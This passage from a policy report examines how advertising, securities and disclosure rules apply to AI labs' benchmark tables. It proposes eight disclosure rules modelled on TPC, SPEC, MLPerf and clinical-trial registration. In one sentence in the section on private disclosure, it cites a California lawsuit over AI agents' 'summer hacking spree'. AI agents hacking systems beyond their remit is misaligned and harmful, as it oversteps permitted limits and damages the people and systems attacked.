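EU law is more demanding when an advertisement identifies a competitor. Directive 2006/114 requires the comparison to be objective, not misleading, and based on "material, relevant, verifiable and representative" features. National courts apply the rule and can require the advertiser to prove its factual claims.

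The EU's highest court has dealt with problems much like those in benchmark tables in cases about supermarkets. In *Lidl Belgium v. Colruyt* (2006), Colruyt had advertised its general price level based on a sample of products. The court ruled that such an ad can mislead if it doesn't reveal that the comparison covers only a sample. An advertiser that leaves out the details of the comparison must also explain how people can easily check them.

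This could be a problem for the four internal benchmarks on which OpenAI reported scores for both Astra and its rivals, because outsiders can't verify the results. OpenAI could perhaps let an independent expert inspect the tests, but it doesn't offer to in the announcement.

In *Carrefour v. ITM* (2017), Carrefour had compared prices in its own hypermarkets with prices in a rival chain's smaller supermarkets. The court ruled that this could mislead shoppers unless the advertisement itself clearly disclosed the difference in store size. A table that compares one model at maximum effort with another at medium effort, or a large model with a small one, could mislead readers in the same way. A clear footnote on the page might be enough, but a reference to page 200 of a system card probably wouldn't be.

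The comparative rules apply only if the advertisement identifies a competitor, explicitly or by implication. They therefore don't cover Anthropic's nine comparisons between Opus 5.5 and Opus 5, although the general ban on misleading advertising still applies. A lab can avoid the stricter comparative rules by comparing a new model only with the lab's own older models.

### Securities law

Anthropic has been publicly traded since 19 November 2026, according to the Associated Press's *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). A misleading claim about Claude could now lead to lawsuits from people who bought Anthropic's shares on the stock market. The basic ban on fraud already applied to the company's private share sales.

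Under Rule 10b-5, the main US rule against securities fraud, investors have to show that a company knowingly or recklessly misled them about something important, and that they lost money as a result. An announcement aimed at customers can support such a claim. In *Carter-Wallace* (1998), an appeals court accepted that drug advertisements in medical journals could mislead investors, because analysts read the ads for technical details. Analysts presumably read benchmark tables for the same reason.

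The Supreme Court held in *Macquarie v. Moab Partners* (2024) that silence alone doesn't violate SEC Rule 10b-5(b), which covers misleading statements, but a half-truth can. A lab that publishes no coding scores is silent, while one that calls its model the best at coding and leaves out the tests it lost has arguably told a half-truth.

Investors who bought shares in the public offering can sue more easily over errors in the registration statement, which a company files before selling shares to the public. They don't have to prove that the company intended to mislead them, so a biased comparison would be riskier in that statement than in a blog post.

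The US cases over exaggerated AI claims, often called "AI washing", have mostly involved cruder problems than misleading benchmark rankings. In 2024 the Securities and Exchange Commission fined two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, a total of $400,000 for false claims about how they used AI. In 2025 it took action against Presto Automation, a listed company whose drive-through ordering system needed far more human help than the company had suggested.

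Investors would also struggle to prove a loss from a biased table. Artificial Analysis and other testers often publish their own results within days, so an inflated lead may not affect the share price for long. A false claim about cost or reliability could do more damage, since its effect on sales might take months to appear.

### Disclosure behind closed doors

Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026) finds that laws and voluntary commitments increasingly focus on disclosure "behind closed doors". The organisation reviewed more than 150 documents to see what 13 developers publish about their models' effects after release. The developers include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta (Smith, *Report on foundation model impacts released*, 2026). The public now knows more about how people use AI, but still doesn't know how common serious incidents are.

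The laws support the review's conclusion, though the review doesn't measure how much information has moved from public to private channels and isn't about benchmark tables. In California, a late change made companies' assessments of risk from internal use confidential instead of public, according to the Assembly analysis. The state's public-records law doesn't apply to those assessments or to incident reports. From 2027, the state will publish an annual summary of the incidents without naming the companies. In the EU, the AI Office can learn a model's size and training compute, but the public doesn't see either.

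Private disclosure lets a lab show a regulator dangerous test results or trade secrets that it could not publish. But the regulator has to get the information first. California Attorney General Bonta's office subpoenaed OpenAI in September (California Attorney General's Office, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) reports the state's complaint that it received little more than public information, "self-serving blog posts" and redacted messages. Confidential reports also don't help a customer who is comparing two models.

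### What no rule reaches

Some common practices are probably legal everywhere the laws above apply, as long as the lab doesn't add a broader claim that they make false:

| Practice | Why current rules probably don't reach it |
|---|---|
| Leaving out a strong rival | No law requires a lab to include any particular competitor |
| Dropping a benchmark after a loss | The AI Office might be able to ask for the score, but the lab doesn't have to publish it |
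| Publishing the best of many runs or variants | No law requires a public count of the attempts |
| Omitting the margin of error | No AI law requires one for capability scores |
| Changing a score without a correction notice | No AI law requires a public record of changes to an announcement |
| Keeping size and training compute from the public | EU law requires them only for regulators and, in part, for other developers |

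Advertising law could apply to the first four in an extreme case, for example if a lab presented a three-point lead as proof that its model was better when it knew the difference was noise. But the regulator or rival would have to learn what the lab had left out, and usually only the lab has those records. A lab that ran 20 benchmarks and published only the eight it won would probably break none of these rules if it claimed to have won only those eight.

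## What rules would make the comparisons fair?

Two rules would probably help readers most. A lab should name the exact version and settings behind every score, and it should list the tests it ran but didn't report. Computer makers and medical researchers already work under similar rules, and their experience suggests that enforcing them is much harder than writing them.

### Advertising rules for computer benchmarks

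The Transaction Processing Performance Council (TPC) is a non-profit industry group that owns several benchmarks for database systems. A company that advertises a TPC score must make its claim specific enough for a knowledgeable reader to check from public information. It must also link to the official result and give the date on which the claim was true. According to a summary by TPC (2019), auditors or reviewers check official results, and the tested system must be on sale within six months.

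In August 2009, Oracle advertised in The Wall Street Journal and The Economist that "Sun + Oracle is Faster" than an IBM system with a published score on the TPC-C benchmark. Oracle said it would announce its own score on 14 October. TPC's *Transaction Processing Performance Council Reprimands Oracle Corporation* (2009) explains that Oracle had no official result when the advertisement ran, so nobody could check the claim. TPC ordered Oracle to stop running the advertisement and fined it $10,000, according to CIO's *Oracle fined by TPC over benchmarking claims*.

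TPC punished Oracle for advertising a score before anyone could verify it, though Oracle's claim turned out to be right. TPC's *Sun SPARC Enterprise T5440 Cluster with Oracle Database 11g* (2009) gives the official score, dated 3 November, as 7.6 million transactions per minute, about a quarter more than IBM's.

The fine was less than a thousandth of the $18 million price of the system Oracle tested, so the bad publicity probably hurt more. TPC also took a month to act, and by then most of the advertisement's audience had presumably seen it. Fines are rare. The previous one was $5,000 for Microsoft in 2005, according to Slashdot's *Oracle Fined For Benchmark Claims* (2009). Under TPC's current policies, a first major violation costs at most $2,000, and only a repeat within four years can cost $10,000. TPC can also issue a press release about the violation or start to expel the member.

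TPC accused Nvidia of running modified versions of a TPC benchmark and comparing the scores with official ones, according to Tom's Hardware's *Industry Group Accuses Nvidia of Twisting TPCx-BB Benchmark Results* (2021). TPC allows modified tests, but a company has to label them "Derived from" the original and can't compare them with official results. Nvidia's blog post about the scores was gone by the time BigDATAwire published *TPC Accuses Nvidia of Violating Rules in Benchmark Test* (2021).

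SPEC, the Standard Performance Evaluation Corporation, has similar rules for its tests of processors and servers. A company must state the basis of its comparison, cite public sources and give the date it looked them up. It can't compare scores from different major versions of a benchmark. Where SPEC allows estimates, the company must mark them clearly, including in graphs. It doesn't have to update a claim when a rival later gets a better score.

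In one of SPEC's invented examples, a company claims the best score "among industry-leading servers", which breaks the rules because nobody can tell which servers count. A company may claim the best score among servers with Art Deco paint, because readers know what that category means, though SPEC concedes it may be silly. Under a similar rule, an AI lab could still claim first place in a very narrow price class if it defined the class.

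SPEC's (2023) general licence requires anyone who uses its software to follow its rules when publishing results, and SPEC can end the licence if a user doesn't fix a violation within 30 days. It can also reject scores after publication. Tom's Hardware's *SPEC invalidates 2600 Intel CPU benchmarks* reports that SPEC did this because Intel's compiler, the program that translates code for the processor, had used unfair optimisations.

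The closest precedent for AI labs is MLPerf, a set of benchmarks from the industry association MLCommons that measure how fast computer systems train and run AI models. The *MLPerf Results Messaging Guidelines* require companies to put the word "unverified" next to any score that MLCommons hasn't reviewed. If a company compares two systems that differ in benchmark version, test category or number of chips, it must say so in the main text, table or figure, not just in a footnote.

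Anyone can report a violation, and the company has three business days to take the material down after MLCommons notifies it. MLCommons can also criticise the company publicly, refuse its future submissions or permanently mark its results as non-compliant.

MLCommons is even stricter with AILuminate, its safety benchmark for chatbots. The *AILuminate Messaging Guidelines* let a lab practise in private but forbid anyone to publish an unofficial score. A lab therefore can't advertise its best practice run. But a critic who gets a worrying result on the practice test can't publish it either, so the "unverified" label seems a better model for other benchmarks.

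These advertising rules cover only the results a company decides to publish. They don't stop a computer maker from testing five systems and submitting only the best one.

### Registering a test in advance

Medical researchers have tried to prevent selective reporting. A clinical trial may measure many outcomes, such as deaths, pain and time in hospital. If the researchers choose the main measure after they see the data, they can pick whichever one favours the drug. They are therefore supposed to name the main measure, called the "primary outcome", in a public registry in advance. The registry dates each entry, so readers can compare the plan with the published paper.

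Since 2005, the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors has required trials to be registered to be considered for publication. ICMJE's *Clinical Trials* says researchers should register them by the time the first patient agrees to take part.

Trial registration may have led researchers to report results more honestly. *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) covers 55 large, publicly funded trials of heart drugs and supplements. Of the 30 published before 2000, 17 showed a significant benefit, compared with 2 of the 25 published later. Registration became common in the later period, but ordinary heart care also improved, which made it harder for a new drug to show a benefit.

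Many researchers still depart from their plans without saying so. *COMPare* (Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues, 2019) checked all 67 trials that five leading medical journals published over six weeks in 2015. All five journals endorsed a standard that requires authors to report every planned outcome and declare any changes, but 58 of the trials (87%) broke it. The papers correctly reported 76% of the planned primary outcomes and 55% of the secondary ones, and they added 365 outcomes without declaring them as new.

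Goldacre and colleagues sent the journals a correction letter about each of the 58 trials. The journals published 23, with a median delay of 99 days. The New England Journal of Medicine and JAMA rejected every letter they received.

The 87% includes trials where the only problem was a secondary outcome. *Estimating the prevalence of discrepancies between study registrations and publications* (2023) combined many audits and estimated that 29% to 37% of studies had a discrepancy in a primary outcome. Many of the audits didn't record whether the researchers had disclosed the change, so the share of studies with an undisclosed change is probably lower.

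Some of the outcome switches in clinical trials look a lot like selective reporting by AI labs. *Discrepancies between pre-specified and reported primary outcomes*, an audit of gastroenterology trials, found major discrepancies in 76 of 285. In 21 of the 76, the researchers left out a registered primary outcome, much as a lab might drop a benchmark. In 13, they promoted a secondary outcome to a primary one.

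US law also requires researchers to submit the results of certain trials to a public database, usually within a year of completion. The US drug regulator found no results for 29.6% of the trials very likely to fall under this law (FDA, 2026). It sent reminders to more than 2,200 companies and researchers. It can impose fines, but FDA's *ClinicalTrials.gov* lists only eight formal notices of noncompliance since 2021 and no fines. Citeline's *Clinical Trial Reporting* says the agency turned down a petition to start imposing fines.

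### What made the rules enforceable

Each of these systems relies on an organization that can withhold something or impose a penalty. TPC, SPEC and MLCommons control the names of their benchmarks and the lists of official results, which computer makers want to use in advertising. Medical journals decide which papers they publish, and researchers need publications for their careers. The FDA can enforce its rules by law.

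How well the rules work depends on whether anyone enforces them. TPC needed only a trivial fine to make Oracle stop its advertisement, while leading journals published trials that broke a standard the journals had endorsed. An editor who enforces the standard may lose an important paper to another journal, whereas TPC's members compete with each other, so they have good reason to report violations.

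AI labs face less pressure of either kind. Anyone can download many of the popular AI benchmarks and publish a score, and a lab announces its models on its own website, where no editor can refuse a misleading table.

### Eight rules for release announcements

Most of the rules below already exist somewhere. For each rule, the table lists a precedent or proposal and a test against a real case.

| Rule | Precedent or proposal | Case | Would readers have seen something different? |
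|---|---|---|---|
| State how you chose the rivals, and the cut-off date | SPEC | OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra table left out Muse Spark 1.3 but included Gemini 3.8 Flash, released the same day | Probably, because a cut-off date couldn't explain why only one was missing |
| Name exact versions | MLPerf | Anthropic compared Claude 3 Opus with a year-old GPT-4 | Yes, the column heading would have shown its age |
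| Use the same settings in every column, or show both sets of scores | MLPerf, which makes companies state differences | Google compared Gemini Ultra's 32-attempt score with GPT-4's single answer | Yes, Gemini Ultra trailed on single answers |
| List every benchmark you ran, or register the list before testing | Clinical trials, *Evaluation Cards* | OpenAI left BIG-Bench Hard out of its GPT-4o announcement | Only if OpenAI had run it |
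| Give a reason for each blank cell | Google's notes on missing scores for Gemini 3 Deep Think | OpenAI left 84 cells in the Astra table blank without a reason | Yes, but the rankings would have stayed the same |
| Report uncertainty and cost | STREAM for uncertainty, TPC for cost | Astra led Gemini 3.8 Flash by 0.3 points on DeepSWE | Yes, the lead was far smaller than the margin of error |
| State the model's size, or a reason for withholding it | Foundation Model Transparency Index | OpenAI withheld GPT-4's size, citing competition and safety | No, OpenAI had already given a reason |
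| Publish corrections | TPC | OpenAI changed Astra's scores after the launch | Yes, without anyone having to compare archived pages |

Rules on versions and settings would have made the biggest difference in these cases. They are also easy to follow, because a lab already has this information for every test it runs itself and can mark the settings of a copied score as "unknown".

The rule on rivals needs a default list, or labs could choose only the rivals that make their own models look good. For example, the list could include the highest-ranked model on sale from each of the top five labs on an independent index, as of a week before the launch, plus the rival closest in price. A lab could add other models, but it would have to explain why it left out any on the default list.

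The same settings don't always suit every model, so a lab should also be free to show each model's best result. It could print one row with every model on a common harness and another with each model on the harness that suits it best. Readers could then see how much of a lead depends on the harness.

Medicine's practice of registering trials is harder to apply to AI. A trial's results don't exist when researchers register it, but a lab tests its model throughout development and may know most of the scores weeks before launch, so registering its list of comparisons the night before launch would be almost useless. A lab could register the list before the last phase of training, or repeat the list from its previous launch and mark any additions. It should also state how many variants of the model it tested. Meta, for example, tested 27 on Chatbot Arena before it released Llama 4.

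The registry would have to keep old versions of each list. *Frequency of multiple changes to prespecified primary outcomes of clinical trials* examined 292 trials at German university hospitals and found that 161 had changed a primary outcome after the study began. In 41 of those 161, the latest registry entry matched the published paper, so only the registry's history showed the change. A lab may have a good reason to change its list, such as discovering a faulty answer key. Goldacre and colleagues counted a switched outcome as correctly reported if the authors declared it, and a registry for AI tests could use the same rule.

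TPC's one-page result for Oracle is a good example of how to report cost. It lists the system's speed, total price and cost per unit of speed together. The equivalent for an AI model is cost per task, because a lower price per token doesn't always mean a lower bill, as Claude Fable 5.2 showed.

The rule on size is the weakest of the eight, because a lab could satisfy it with a stock sentence about competition. It would work better if labs had to justify each missing fact separately. A lab could also give a range instead of an exact figure.

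TPC's rule on corrections requires more than a list of changes. If TPC finds a small deviation from its rules in a published result, the company that published it has 30 days to add a statement explaining the deviation and estimating its effect on the score, or TPC withdraws the result. Under a similar rule, a lab that changed a score by ten points would have to explain how much of the change came from a bug, a new setting or another run.

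### A sample disclosure box

The box below is for an invented Model A. It would go directly under the comparison table. The ± figures are 95% margins of error.

| Model A, released 15 June | |
|---|---|
| Rivals | Highest-ranked model on sale from each of the other two leading labs on an independent index, as of 8 June |
| Versions | Model A (15 June), Model B (2 May), Model C (20 April) |
| Settings | Models A and B: maximum effort, one attempt, standard public harness. Model C: unknown |
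| Science, 400 questions | A: 84% ± 4. B: 81% ± 4. C: 80%, copied from its lab |
| Coding, 100 tasks | A: 55% ± 10. B: 53% ± 10. C: blank |
| Best result for A in coding | 62%, with its lab's own harness and three attempts |
| Cost per coding task | A: $1.20. B: $0.90. A's best result: $3.60 |
| Blank cells | C's terms of use forbid customers to publish test results, and its lab has published no coding score |
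| Benchmarks run | 12 registered on 1 April and 2 added later. A leads on 8 of the 14. All scores are in a linked file |
| Variants tested | 3 |
| Size | Training compute: 5 × 10²⁵ operations. Parameters withheld because they would help rivals estimate the cost of running the model |
| Corrections | 18 June: B's science score changed from 79% to 81% after a grading error |

Without the box, the lab could print Model A's best coding score, 62%, next to the 48% Model B scored at medium effort, which looks like a 14-point lead. With equal settings, the lead is 2 points, well within the margin of error.

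A link to the details wouldn't be enough. Oracle once claimed that one of its servers ran Oracle and Java software "twice as fast as IBM's fastest computer". NAD, the US advertising industry's self-regulator, found that Oracle's evidence didn't support such a broad claim and that a disclosure on the company's website couldn't fix it. It recommended that Oracle drop the claim.

### Objections

None of the eight rules requires a lab to run a rival's model. A small lab can copy a published score and give its source and date. If there isn't one, it can leave the cell blank and say why. Running the tests itself could be expensive. ARC Prize spent about $19,000 and $26,000 on its two main runs of GPT-6 Astra. At $20,000 per test, running five rivals on 20 benchmarks would cost $2 million, which OpenAI or Anthropic can afford for a major launch but a university can't.

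Refusals and contract terms can make a fair test impossible, but a lab can still explain why a comparison is missing. If a rival's terms forbid publishing the results, customers also learn about that restriction from the explanation.

The lab may also test a rival's model badly, on purpose or through lack of practice. TPC treats tests of a competitor's product as a special case because the tester doesn't benefit from getting the best possible result. If the competitor gives permission, the normal rules apply. Otherwise, a separate procedure governs how others review and challenge the result. An AI lab can hardly ask permission before a secret launch, but it could give the rival its test logs afterwards and publish any objection the rival raises.

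Trade secrets are a better reason to withhold a model's architecture than its test settings. A list of internal benchmarks could reveal what a lab is working on, such as a new robotics product. The lab could describe these benchmarks in general terms and still count them in the total.

The risk of misuse is a reason to withhold dangerous questions and methods, but not the score or its margin of error. STREAM exempts details that an independent body has seen, and the same exemption would work here.

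A fixed list of benchmarks would invite labs to train for those tests. Baack and colleagues link this to Goodhart's law, the idea that a measure stops being informative once people aim for it. SPEC's trouble with Intel's compiler shows that this can happen even when an experienced organization runs the benchmark. A rule could instead require labs to report every benchmark they run, which would leave them free to replace old tests. Private questions that change regularly would also help limit training for the tests.

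Checking results before a launch could delay it, which is a serious objection. Companies that submit MLPerf results for review may not publish them before the official date. A similar schedule would suit AI labs badly because they release models so often. Google, for example, released four versions of Gemini Flash in less than four months. TPC's approach is more practical. It lets companies advertise results that are still under review and withdraws any that fail. Similarly, a lab could publish the disclosure box at launch and correct it later. Most of the entries come straight from the test logs, so filling it in shouldn't take more than a few hours.

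### Who could enforce the rules?

| Enforcer | What it can withhold | Rules it could enforce best | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark owners | The benchmark's name, a "verified" label and private questions | Versions, settings and uncertainty | Little control over tests that anyone can download |
| Leaderboards | A ranking | Versions, variants and cost | Labs can advertise other scores |
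| Outside auditors | Their approval | Full list of tests, and corrections | The lab usually pays them and sets their task |
| Large buyers | A contract | Rivals, settings and cost | They may keep what they learn private |
| Regulators | Access to the market, where the law allows it | Full list of tests, and size | Slow, and often reluctant to punish |

Benchmark owners could start soonest, because they don't need a new law. The owner of a new benchmark could register its name as a trademark and require an "unverified" label on any score it hasn't checked. The label would be common at first, since *Evaluation Cards* reports that 98.2% of the model-benchmark pairs in its collection had results from only one party. If the questions are private, the owner can also run every model itself under the same settings, as ARC Prize does.

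Some benchmark owners depend on the companies they would have to police. Baack and colleagues found that, for benchmarks in 2025's announcements, 43.9% of benchmark authors worked in industry and 39.0% in academia. For benchmarks published that year, the industry share was 49.3%. OpenAI owns most of the problems in FrontierMath. TPC's members are also computer companies, but there are many of them and they watch each other, a protection that is missing when a single lab owns a benchmark.

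A leaderboard's operators can refuse to rank a model until the lab names the exact version and says how many variants it tested. Arena has already promised to mark some scores as provisional if they follow heavy private testing. Such rules work only while labs care about the ranking, and a lab that dislikes them can advertise its place on another leaderboard.

Auditors could check information that outside testers can't see, including benchmarks a lab ran but left out of its announcement. The six companies that have promised the White House they will hire auditors could also ask them to compare test logs with announcements, which would add a modest amount of work.

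A bank or government department that spends millions on AI could demand the disclosure box before it signs a contract. It has a direct interest in the answers, particularly on cost and on settings it can buy. Smaller customers would benefit only if the contract required the lab to publish the box.

Regulators have the strongest formal powers, since they can demand internal records and impose fines. But the FDA's record on clinical trials suggests that companies can ignore a legal duty for years without punishment. A regulator would probably help most by demanding the list of benchmarks a lab ran, because a lab hiding a bad result has little reason to show that list to anyone who can't compel it.
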